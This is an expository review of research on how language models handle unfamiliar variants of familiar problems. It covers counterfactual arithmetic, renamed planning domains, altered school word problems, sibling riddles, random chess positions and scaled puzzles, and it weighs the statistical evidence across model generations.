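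Researchers check in several ways that two versions of a problem are equally difficult. In planning problems, they can rename everything and leave the rules alone, so that a conventional planning program does equally well on both versions. In word problems, they can add control questions that need the same arithmetic, or adjust for the size of the numbers. Many of McCoy and colleagues' tasks involve single letters, but language models process text in larger chunks, so the researchers tested whether the models could spell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each spelled more than 99% of 1,000 words correctly, so an inability to spell cannot explain the failures.

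### Rare tasks and improbable answers

The 2023 study covered eleven tasks and separated the effect of a rare task from that of an improbable answer. To vary the probability of the answer, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site and used a language model to replace some words with unlikely ones of the same length. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" For the least probable set, they also shuffled all the words except the first and last.

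GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences written in rot-13 but only 13% of shuffled ones. When reversing a list of words, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was an ordinary sentence and 53% of the time if the answer was an improbable one. It also did worse on a rarer version of a task. Pig Latin is a children's word game that moves the opening consonants of each word to the end, and GPT-4 translated 42% of sentences correctly into the usual form and 23% into a rare form.

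Doing worse when the answer is improbable is only partly a defect. Someone who misreads a letter in an ordinary sentence will probably notice, because the result is not a word or does not fit. Errors in a shuffled sentence are much harder to notice, so even a careful person would miss more of them. But a careful person would make few errors in the first place, and the drop from 51% to 13% suggests that GPT-4 made many and relied on guesswork to repair them.

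In 2024, McCoy and colleagues gave o1-preview some of the same tests, leaving out the largest sets because of the cost. It usually did better than the earlier models, but like them it was more accurate when the answer was more probable. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

However, o1-preview scored about the same on the common and rare versions of five tasks. For example, it formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%. All five earlier models in the comparison had shown large gaps between the two versions on at least some of the tasks.

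These near-equal scores could reflect a ceiling effect, where the test is too easy to reveal a gap. If rarity doubles a model's error rate, the rate might rise from 0.1% to 0.2% on an easy task, a change too small to notice, but from 20% to 40% on a hard one.

To test for this, McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. In the original sorting task, the first letter of each word was usually enough to order the list. In the new version, every word began with "i", so the model had to compare later letters, and it now did substantially better at alphabetical than reverse alphabetical order. For the ciphers, they varied how probable the hidden sentence was. Shifts of 13 and 12 were about equally easy when the sentence was ordinary, but the shift of 13 was easier when the sentence was improbable.

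OpenAI hid o1-preview's chain of thought but reported its length in tokens, which gives another measure of difficulty. The model used more tokens when the answer was improbable. It also used far more on the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks than on the common ones, even though its accuracy was almost the same. For the other three tasks, the length hardly differed between versions. On the cipher and acronym tasks, o1-preview seems to have made up for unfamiliarity by reasoning longer. If so, accuracy gaps that disappear at a high reasoning effort setting might return at a low one.

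The probability of an answer can affect a model's chain of thought. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 decoded a shift cipher correctly but kept doubting its answer because the text "does not make sense in English". R1 also failed to encode a message with a shift of three, although its intermediate steps were right. These are single examples, so they are weak evidence of how often R1 fails. Nobody seems to have rerun McCoy and colleagues' tests on a later model, and it is unknown whether the gaps they found in o1-preview have closed.

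### Rules that make the usual answer wrong

A stricter kind of variant changes a well-known problem so that the usual answer becomes wrong. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three closed doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. But if the doors are transparent and the contestant has picked the car, switching loses. A model that still recommends switching has probably recognized the puzzle and missed the change, which makes the cause of this error easier to identify than the cause of most wrong answers.

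Counterfactual tasks apply the same idea more systematically, keeping the procedure but changing an assumption that usually goes unstated. For example, 15 + 26 is 41 in ordinary arithmetic but 42 in base 9, which carries at nine instead of ten. A model that answers 41 has fallen back on base 10. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 on default and counterfactual versions of 11 tasks, according to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023).

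A model might fail such a task simply because it did not understand the new assumption, so the study included an easier question to check comprehension of the changed rule. In base 9, for example, one could ask which number follows 8 (the answer is 10). GPT-4 usually passed these checks, but it and the other models did substantially worse on the counterfactual versions, whether or not the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning. In most cases they still did better than chance.

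*Reasoning or Reciting?* interprets the gap as a sign of limits in the models' abstract ability to solve the tasks. The comprehension check only partly supports this, because it shows that a model knows the new rule, not that the new rule is as easy to apply as the familiar one. A person who has added in base 10 since childhood will be slower and less accurate in base 9, but this does not mean that they only recite memorized sums. The scores are about equally consistent with a model that has a general method but executes it badly without practice and with one that has several narrow methods.

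All three models predate reasoning models, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. Reinforcement learning has made models much better at writing out each step, which should help them with an unfamiliar rule.

### Planning with meaningless names

Blocksworld is a standard problem in automated planning research. Blocks sit on a table or on one another, and the solver has to list the moves, one block at a time, that produce a required arrangement. Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with unrelated names for the actions and relations. The prompt still states every rule, so a solver doesn't need the original names.

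This pair meets the condition of equal difficulty unusually well, because every plan that works in one version works in the other after renaming, and the conventional planner Fast Downward solves all the problems in both. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) tested language models on 600 problems that have three to five blocks and take 2 to 16 moves to solve. They also made a version with random strings as names. The table shows the share solved when the prompt contained no worked example.

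| Model | Ordinary names | Unrelated names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 0% | |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% | |
| o1-mini | 56.6% | 19.1% | 3.5% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |

No chat model reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld, even with a worked example, though several could plan passably when the names were ordinary. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) gave GPT-4 a dictionary of the new names, but it solved only 10% of the problems, compared with about 35% when the names were ordinary. Language models are good at translation, so GPT-4 could apparently both translate and plan but not combine the two. Similarly, the small models in OMEGA practised two skills and then failed on problems that needed both.

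o1-preview was far better and still lost almost half its successes when the names changed. Valmeekam and colleagues added the random strings in case the Mystery problems had leaked into the training data. The further fall to 37.3% is consistent with a leak, but they also moved the problems from ordinary prose into a formal planning language, so the two scores differ for more than one reason. In another planning problem, which involves delivering packages, o1-preview solved 94% of 200 tasks with ordinary names and 52% with new ones.

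Accuracy can fall gradually as more names change. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) took 40 Blocksworld problems and replaced a quarter, half, three quarters and then all of the names with meaningless ones. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older chat model, solved 27 of the problems with their original names, then 25, 19, 15 and 16. The small rise at the end is probably noise. The model always attempted a plan, but more of its plans contained malformed moves or moves that the rules did not allow at that point. Its final score of 40% looks surprisingly high compared with those of the other chat models. The problems may have been easier, since half of the set they were drawn from need four moves or fewer.

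The best evidence on later generations comes from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), whose results extend to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model. The paper tests models on 45 new tasks in each of eight planning domains, including Blocksworld, and on a second version of each task in which random strings replace all the names. Some of the Blocksworld tasks have hundreds of blocks. The tasks are hard enough to prevent a ceiling effect in most domains, but the scores are therefore not directly comparable with those on the original 600 problems.

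| Model | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random strings | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 0.94 |

Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner that won part of the 2023 planning competition, solved 234 tasks with either set of names. Gemini 3.1 Pro roughly matched it even when the names were meaningless.

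Newer generations have narrowed this gap, though not at every step. Gemini 3 Pro solved many more tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro but lost about the same proportion of its successes when the names changed. The developer also matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved fewer tasks than GPT-5 with ordinary names but kept more of its successes when the names changed, so a higher score on the familiar version did not guarantee a smaller gap.

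The remaining gap for Gemini 3.1 Pro is 14 tasks out of 245. Its score fell in seven of the eight domains and rose by four tasks in Transport. Gemini 3 Pro also solved four more Blocksworld tasks with random strings than with ordinary names, so differences of a few tasks in one domain are probably chance. But a fall in seven of eight domains suggests that names still make a small difference.

A model may recognize a familiar problem even when its names are replaced with random ones. In the chain of thought that Google's models show, Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified a disguised problem from its structure. For example, it recognized the warehouse puzzle Sokoban from the rules for pushing boxes on a grid. It recognized the problem consistently in four domains and never in the other four. The model lost seven tasks in each group, which is 7% of its successes in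 the domains it recognized and 5% in the others. If recognition explained the high score, the losses should have been larger in the domains it never recognized.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer chains of thought when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. o1-preview had done something similar with rare ciphers. In both cases, accuracy alone understates the effect of unfamiliarity, because users also wait longer and pay more. This series has no results for Gemini 4 or GPT-6.

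### Changed names and numbers in school mathematics

GSM8K is a public collection of about 8,500 word problems that need only basic arithmetic. Because it is public, a model may have learned some of its questions and answers. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and generated 50 new versions of each. It tested 25 models, with eight worked examples in every prompt. It also included harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with an added clause that doesn't affect the answer.

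| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing the numbers lowered the smaller models' scores more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that current models are incapable of genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate steps from their training data. The table gives little support for this for the strongest models. GPT-4o scored the same on old and new questions, and o1-mini did slightly better on the new ones. Adding conditions lowered small models' scores badly and o1-preview's almost not at all, but the questions with added conditions are longer and are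 not paired variants of the originals.

The original analysis also compared the 50 scores on new versions with the score on the originals as if that score were exact, although it comes from only 100 questions. If those questions were a random sample, a score of 96% would have a standard error of √(0.96 × 0.04 / 100), or about two percentage points, so o1-preview's fall of 3.3 points could easily be chance. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov raised this sort of objection in 2025. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that the answer depends on one's assumptions, and accepted that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions. They did not think extensive testing would add much to the paper.

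Treating the old and new questions as separate samples has its own drawback, because it ignores that each new version belongs with one of the originals. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, used a method that takes account of this. For a question made from template t, they estimated

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·V + u_t,

where p is the model's chance of answering correctly, V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version, and u_t allows each template its own difficulty. The drop appears as a negative b. They reran 20 of the open models, and b differed significantly from zero for only eight.

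That is much weaker than a universal decline, but the other twelve models may also have been affected, since a modest drop is hard to detect with only one original for each template. In the first study, 21 of the 25 models did better on the originals than on a typical set of new versions. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those questions happened to contain easier numbers, every model would look worse on the new ones.

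Długosz and colleagues found that the numbers in the new versions are larger. They measured a question's numerical load by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers, so each additional digit adds about one. A question containing 44 and 58 has a load of 3.4, and one with 440 and 580 has a load of 5.4. When they added numerical load to the equation, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

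The effect of changing the prompt also varied across the eight models. One small model, phi-2, no longer showed a significant drop when it could write a program to do the calculation, which suggests that its arithmetic was weak. Another, gemma-2b, no longer showed a significant drop when the prompt made it list the given quantities first, so it may have mixed up which number belonged to what. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which the researchers found no explanation except the repetition of learned patterns.

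Długosz and colleagues argue that arithmetic errors should not count as failures of reasoning. This is a fair reply to the claim that the models cannot reason. It matters less to someone who wants to rely on them, because a model that calculates well with small numbers but badly with large ones is still unreliable on less familiar problems.

These objections do not overturn the results for questions with irrelevant clauses. Compared with versions that change only names and numbers, the drops in the table range from 15 points for o1-preview to 60 for Phi-3.5-mini. These drops are far too large for the choice of test to explain, and the 2026 re-evaluation did not cover these questions. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of them are smaller than average. The total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five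 small kiwis and answered 185. Some models did no better even when given eight worked examples that all solved the same question without the clause.

An added clause may change what a reasonable reader takes the question to be, because people expect the details of a school problem to matter. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. o1-preview and o1-mini left the donated items out of the comparison, which is wrong but easy to understand. Another question asks what a customer should pay now and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took 10% off, which no sensible reading allows. Testing people on the same questions would show how much of the drop in the models' scores comes from ambiguity.

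o1-preview is the newest model in either study. For changes of name and number, the gap had already become small or disappeared in the strongest models of 2024. For irrelevant clauses it was still large, and these two studies cannot show whether later generations have closed it.

### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

GSM-Symbolic used many questions and asked each version once. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) instead used a few very simple questions and asked each at least 30 times. In its "Alice in Wonderland" problem, Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model has to say how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. The four variations differ only in the values of N and M, which never exceed seven.

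Most chat models did poorly, and some never gave a right answer. The best averages were 59% for GPT-4o, 51% for Claude 3 Opus and 48% for GPT-4. However, GPT-4 was right almost every time on one variation and almost never on another. Chance cannot explain this difference, because if GPT-4's true success rate were 50% on every variation, it would get two or fewer right in a series of 30 attempts less than once in a million series. The size of the numbers in the problem cannot explain it either, since they are all small.

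Three control questions about the same family asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. The last is the most informative, because its answer is also M + 1 and a model has to count Alice as a girl to get it. Models that had failed on the original question mostly did well on all three, with little difference between variations. They could evidently read the numbers, add them and keep track of who is female, but they were unreliable at answering from the brother's point of view, from which Alice is a sister.

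In one respect this is stronger evidence than GSM-Symbolic, because the changes are so slight that they seem unlikely to affect the difficulty. But the experiment covers only one type of problem, which Nezhurina and colleagues name as its main limitation. It also does not measure how far each variation is from the training data. It shows that the models were inconsistent across equivalent problems, but does not explain why one pair of numbers would be easier than another.

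The question became public in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a month later, answered nearly all the variations correctly and did just as well when Bob replaced Alice. But it did badly on an unpublished version that mentions both Alice and Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original had leaked into its training data. To test whether a leak could have this effect, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original question. The model went from almost no right answers to nearly perfect scores on most variations, but still failed on the version with both names. Contamination can therefore produce this pattern, but it may not explain Claude's results, because there was very little time between the question's publication and Claude's release.

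For reasoning models, the researchers therefore used versions that the models were less likely to have seen in training. One replaces brothers and sisters with male and female friends and adds a sentence clarifying who is friends with whom. The table compares average accuracy on this version with scores on the 2024 AIME, a far harder exam.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Alice's friends |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 64.7% | 69.8% |
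| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 52.9% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 0.3% |

The last model was trained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning models and comes close to R1 on the examination, but it almost never solved the simpler problem. The s1.1 model, also trained by imitation on a small set of worked solutions, did better than R1. Scores in competition mathematics therefore predicted performance on this problem poorly.

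Reasoning training helped overall. The researchers averaged results over the friends version and two harder versions with more relatives or colleagues to track. DeepSeek-V3, the chat model from which DeepSeek built R1, scored well below 20%, while most of the larger open reasoning models scored between 30% and 60%. R1's accuracy still varied greatly from one set of numbers to another. On variations with low accuracy, chat models tended to repeat the same wrong answer, so taking the most common of several answers, which had helped R1-Zero on the AIME, would not have corrected them.

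Only o1-preview and o3-mini did well consistently, averaging above 70% with scores that varied little when the numbers in the problem changed. Nezhurina and colleagues could not rule out contamination for either model, because OpenAI does not publish its training data. None of the models in these results is newer than mid-2025. The original problem is now so well known that a later model might have memorized the answer, so a fair rerun would need unpublished versions.

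## Chess positions and cognitive tests given to successive generations

Comparing how well successive generations handle unfamiliar problems is easiest when the test stays fixed and only the model changes. Pleiss and colleagues built such a test from chess positions at three levels of familiarity. They first posted their study in January 2026 with three generations of OpenAI's models, and added models from Anthropic and Google in a later revision.

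### Three sets of 500 positions

The common positions come from well-known openings. The near-familiar positions come from random moves and look like badly played openings, with almost all the pieces still on the board. The random positions come from scattering pieces over the board, with fewer pawns than in a real game because much of what players know about strategy depends on pawn structure.

Each model received a position as a line of text that lists the pieces row by row, and recommended one move. Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, then valued the position before and after that move. The centipawn loss is

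loss = max(0, value before − value after),

measured in hundredths of a pawn from the moving player's side. A loss below 10 is about as good as the engine's own choice, and a loss well above 100 is a blunder. An illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000, the same as being checkmated.

One baseline, a program that picks legal moves at random, shows how well a player can do knowing only the rules. The other is Leela Chess Zero, a neural network built for chess, which shows what a specialized system can do with two seconds per position.

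### Results with little reasoning

The main comparison used GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort. Across all 1,500 positions, GPT-3.5 recommended an illegal move 74.7% of the time, GPT-4o 41.5% and GPT-5 33.8%. The table shows how much each new generation reduced the average loss.

| Step | Common | Near-familiar | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o | 70.7% | 35.16% | 9.08% |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 (minimal effort) | 69.92% | 10.77% | 5.73% |

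Both steps removed about 70% of the loss on common positions but very little of the loss on random ones. Pleiss and colleagues concluded that returns diminish outside the training distribution. Extending the trend, they projected that after two more generations the improvement per generation would fall to about 2% on random positions and 1% on near-familiar ones.

Most of the loss on random positions comes from the penalty for illegal moves. This is clearest in a second analysis, in which the researchers rescored the answers using notation that names each move's start and end squares (g8f6) instead of the usual notation (such as Nf6). Each answer gave its move in both notations.

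| Model | Illegal: common | Illegal: near-familiar | Illegal: random | Loss: common | Loss: near-familiar | Loss: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% | 648 | 893 | 989 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% | 175 | 514 | 849 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% | 56 | 441 | 838 |
| GPT-5, moderate effort | 0% | 0% | 12.4% | 9 | 70 | 287 |

At minimal effort, GPT-5 made illegal moves on 65% of random positions, and its legal moves lost 537 on average. With each illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000, its overall average loss was 838 (0.65 × 1,000 + 0.35 × 537), of which 650 came from the penalty. Pleiss and colleagues report that its legal moves on these positions were no better than random ones. On common positions, its legal moves lost about a quarter as much as random play.

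Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, both newer than GPT-5, also broke the rules more often as the positions became less familiar. Claude's rate of illegal moves was 2.2% on common positions, 17.0% on near-familiar ones and 72.0% on random ones. The last figure partly reflects the set-up. Anthropic's interface requires a limit on answer length, which the researchers set at 1,024 tokens. On 200 of the 500 random positions, Claude began to reason at length in ordinary prose, which the prompt did not allow, and was cut off at the limit. It did this mainly on unfamiliar positions. Almost all of these 200 answers counted as illegal moves. Without them the rate is 54.3%, still far above the other two sets, but the remaining 300 positions are probably not typical.

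### A gap that narrows and widens at once

Pleiss and colleagues also compared GPT-5 at minimal and moderate effort. In the main scoring, its loss at moderate effort was about 77% lower on common positions, at 11.72, and 64.69% lower on random positions, at 298.81. The random-position figures imply a loss of about 846 at minimal effort.

| Reasoning effort | Common | Random | Difference | Ratio |
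|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 51 | 846 | 795 | 16 |
| Moderate | 11.72 | 298.81 | 287 | 25 |

The first version of the paper defined the generalization gap as the difference between the loss on random positions and the loss on common ones, and the revision defines it as their ratio. Reasoning narrowed the gap by almost two thirds under the first definition but widened it by more than half under the second. The loss fell by 547 centipawns on random positions and only 40 on common ones, so the difference shrank. But the loss on common positions was much smaller to begin with, so it fell by a larger proportion and the ratio grew.

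When a model is nearly perfect on familiar problems, a small change in its loss on them can change the ratio greatly. If GPT-5 halved its loss of 11.72 on common positions, hardly any game would turn out differently, but the ratio would double to 51. Switching to the second notation, which the researchers scored with a shallower engine search, raises the ratio at moderate effort from 25 to 31 but changes the difference only from 287 to 278. The ratio does show that reasoning helped proportionally more on common positions. But the loss on unfamiliar positions matters most to anyone who has to rely on the model there. That loss fell by almost two thirds and was still about three pawns per move, enough to lose most games.

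The choice between percentages and centipawns also affects a claim about what reasoning does. GPT-5 used an average of about 3,400 tokens on a common position, 11,800 on a near-familiar one and 17,000 on a random one. Pleiss and colleagues divided the percentage improvement by the number of tokens and found the lowest yield on random positions, which they took as a sign that reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve what it has memorized. In centipawns, however, each token reduced the loss by about 0.032 on random positions and 0.012 on common ones. Random positions left more room for improvement, so this doesn't prove the opposite, but the yield per token is poor evidence for the retrieval theory.

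### Are the returns diminishing?

Three models give only two steps between generations, which is very little to extrapolate from. The size of the slowdown also depends on the notation. Improvement on random positions fell from 9.08% to 5.73% in the main scoring and from 14% to 1% in the second.

The minimal reasoning effort is a bigger problem. OpenAI's default for GPT-5 is medium, and reasoning accounts for much of the difference between the newer generations and GPT-4o. In the second scoring, the loss on random positions falls by 66% from GPT-4o to GPT-5 with moderate effort, compared with 14% in the previous step, so progress sped up on this comparison. Turning reasoning down is a sensible way to isolate the other changes between generations, but a trend measured that way cannot be used to predict how models will perform when they reason.

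Broader measures also suggest that tests of models without reasoning miss much of the recent progress. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many tests into a capability index. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on this index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), more than 50 models played whole games against an opponent that moved at random. Many could not beat it consistently, and reasoning models did clearly better than the rest. Doroshenko (2026) reported in *AI Benchmark Digest* that by May 2026, GPT-5.5 at medium effort led that test's ranking with a rating of 1532. That is about the level of an ordinary club player, if the scale matches human ratings.

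Nobody seems to have given the random positions to GPT-5's successors. The closest substitute is Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), which has 100 positions from games that begin with six random moves by each side and continue with an engine playing at varying strength. The model has to find the single best move in each position. The positions are new but come from play, so they resemble the near-familiar set more than the random one.

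In December 2025 the best model solved fewer than 40% of the puzzles. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol solved 64%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). The share of failures fell by at least 40% in seven months. This is hard to reconcile with a near-halt in progress on near-familiar positions, though the puzzles test whether a model finds the best move, which is a different measure from average loss.

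Epoch AI also tested five people, which Pleiss and colleagues did not. The players were rated between 1700 and 2400, and each tried about 20 of the puzzles and solved between 40% and 75% of them. Their samples were slightly harder than the full set, so the comparison is rough, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored within the range of good human players.

### Why illegal moves are the stronger evidence

Without a human baseline, a high loss on random positions is ambiguous, because people would probably choose worse moves there too. Strong players rely on recognizing familiar arrangements of pieces, and a random board has few. It also has fewer pawns and more pieces open to attack, so a careless move may do more damage than it would in an opening. Pleiss and colleagues accept this ambiguity and describe the losses as consistent with the general difficulty of new positions. They also accept that they cannot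 vary familiarity while holding everything else fixed, because a position that never occurs in human games will nearly always look different from those that do.

A player who knows the rules can check whether a move is legal by following a fixed procedure, which takes no judgement or experience. An unfamiliar position should therefore make the check slower but not less accurate. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment by Reingold and Sheridan (2023) in which novices and experts had to detect checks, with pieces shown as either the usual symbols or letters. The letters slowed them down, but both groups made errors less than 1% of the time. This supports the argument but doesn't prove it, because the task was much simpler than choosing a move from a line of text.

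However, legal moves are harder to find in the random positions because the side to move more often has its king under attack, or in check. A player in check must deal with the attack immediately, and any other move is illegal. The side to move was in check in 54% of the random positions, 3.4% of the near-familiar ones and 0.4% of the common ones. In one random position, GPT-3.5 chose a pawn promotion and GPT-5 at minimal effort chose a knight capture, and both moves were illegal because they left the king in check. At moderate effort, GPT-5 found a legal reply to the check, but it lost 992 centipawns.

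At moderate effort, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 21.9% of the random positions where it was in check, but only 0.9% of the others. It could evidently read an unfamiliar board and move the pieces correctly, and nearly all its remaining errors concerned check. This difference also weakens another explanation, that models fail because the text describing a random board breaks into unusual tokens that are hard to read. If reading were the main obstacle, GPT-5 should also have failed often when it was not in check.

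Being in check does not fully explain why the models make more illegal moves on random boards. In positions without check, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves still rose from 32.7% on near-familiar boards to 51.7% on random ones. GPT-5 at moderate effort made no illegal moves in the 17 near-familiar positions where it was in check. If its true error rate in such positions had been 21.9%, the chance of that result would have been only about 1.5%. The checks on random boards may be harder to spot, but unfamiliarity probably contributes as well.

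Results from a much smaller network cast doubt on Pleiss and colleagues' suggestion that the failures point to a limit of current architectures. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on chess alone. It consistently chose legal moves in positions very unlike its training data, although it was weaker than conventional search programs in a variant of chess that shuffles the starting position. A transformer can therefore learn rules that hold on unfamiliar boards, at least when it learns only chess. General models may fail because of how they learn chess, not because transformers cannot represent its rules.

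### Intelligence tests for six Gemini models

Chess tests one narrow skill. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) compares generations on a range of abilities. The researchers, who work mainly at Google, first adapted the WAIS-IV, a standard intelligence test for adults, and gave it to six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average score for people is 100, and about two thirds score between 85 and 115.

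The models scored 114 to 145 on verbal comprehension and 139 to 150 on working memory. On perceptual reasoning, which uses pictures and patterns, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81, and the others scored 50 to 58, which is below over 99% of people. Human labels such as "working memory" may not fit language models, because a person has to remember a list of digits, whereas a model has the whole list in its prompt.

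Scores near the top and bottom of the human scale leave little room to measure progress, so the researchers wrote a new test with 428 questions in nine parts. They gave it to three generations of Gemini, each in a smaller version (Flash) and a larger one (Pro). The table gives the results for the Pro models on six of the parts.

| Task | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
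| Defining words | 96.7% | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| Reversing a list of digits | 55.6% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Balancing scales, in words | 61.5% | 89.7% | 97.4% |
| Balancing scales, in pictures | 28.2% | 69.2% | 97.4% |
| Completing a visual pattern | 35.6% | 62.2% | 80.0% |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 55.1% | 63.3% | 79.6% |

The two balancing tasks are the closest to paired variants. Both present equations as sets of balanced scales and ask which shapes would balance another scale, but one describes the scales in words and the other shows them in pictures. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues emphasize that the ability developed much faster on the verbal version. This was true up to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 20 points lower on the pictures. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 38 of 39 questions correctly on each version, so by then the gap had disappeared or become too small for this test to detect.

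The models lagged most at finding what is missing from a picture. The researchers tested this by generating images, such as a person wearing a backpack, and erasing one essential part, such as the straps. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 16 points higher than 2.5 Pro, twice the gain of the previous generation. The test had only 49 questions, so these figures are uncertain, but they suggest improvement. The researchers nevertheless describe this kind of ability as largely stagnant and suggest that more data and computing power may not be enough to fix it. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues found a similarly uneven pattern in visual reasoning among OpenAI's models, from o1 to GPT-5.4.

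The researchers estimated each model's odds of a right answer, adjusting for the difficulty of each question. Gemini 3.1 Pro's odds were 52 times those of Gemini 1.5 Flash. On a question that 1.5 Flash had an even chance of answering correctly, 3.1 Pro would be right about 98% of the time. The logarithm of the odds rose by 1.80 from 1.5 Pro to 2.5 Pro and by 1.63 from 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro. Progress was therefore almost steady on this scale, even though many of the raw scores were levelling off near 100%.

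These gains are weak evidence about how the models handle unfamiliar problems. The researchers wrote the questions for the study, so the models are unlikely to have memorized them, but most belong to well-known types, such as the balanced-scale and incomplete-pattern puzzles common in intelligence tests and puzzle books. The test also has no matching set of familiar questions, so it cannot measure a generalization gap.

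The researchers chose mostly rare words for the vocabulary questions to make them harder, but the models did about as well on the rare words as on the common ones. The researchers had judged rarity from a database of film and television subtitles. A word such as "investiture", one of their difficult examples, is rare in dialogue but much less so in history books and news reports.

The tests of working memory go far beyond human limits, with lists of up to 1,600 items to copy, reverse or sort. Gemini 3.0 Flash and 3.1 Pro got every question right. But each question offers four possible answers, and a model can often rule out a wrong one by finding a single misplaced item, which is easier than writing out the whole list correctly.

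## Puzzles made longer until models fail

The Gemini test used lists of up to 1,600 items to make a familiar task longer without changing its rules. Researchers do the same with simple puzzles, increasing their size in steps to find where accuracy falls. A program can generate new instances and check every move, so there is no fixed answer key for a model to memorize. The small models trained only on four-letter strings failed as soon as the length changed. Commercial models have been trained on problems of many lengths, so it is harder to predict where they will fail.

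### Four puzzles and a collapse

The best-known study of this kind comes from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding or jumping into a single empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
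- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World is a version of the Blocksworld planning problem.

The researchers compared models with and without reasoning: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with the chat model DeepSeek-V3. They also tested o3-mini. They analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size and counted any attempt with an illegal move as a failure. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

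On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on the largest. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which need 127 and 255 moves.

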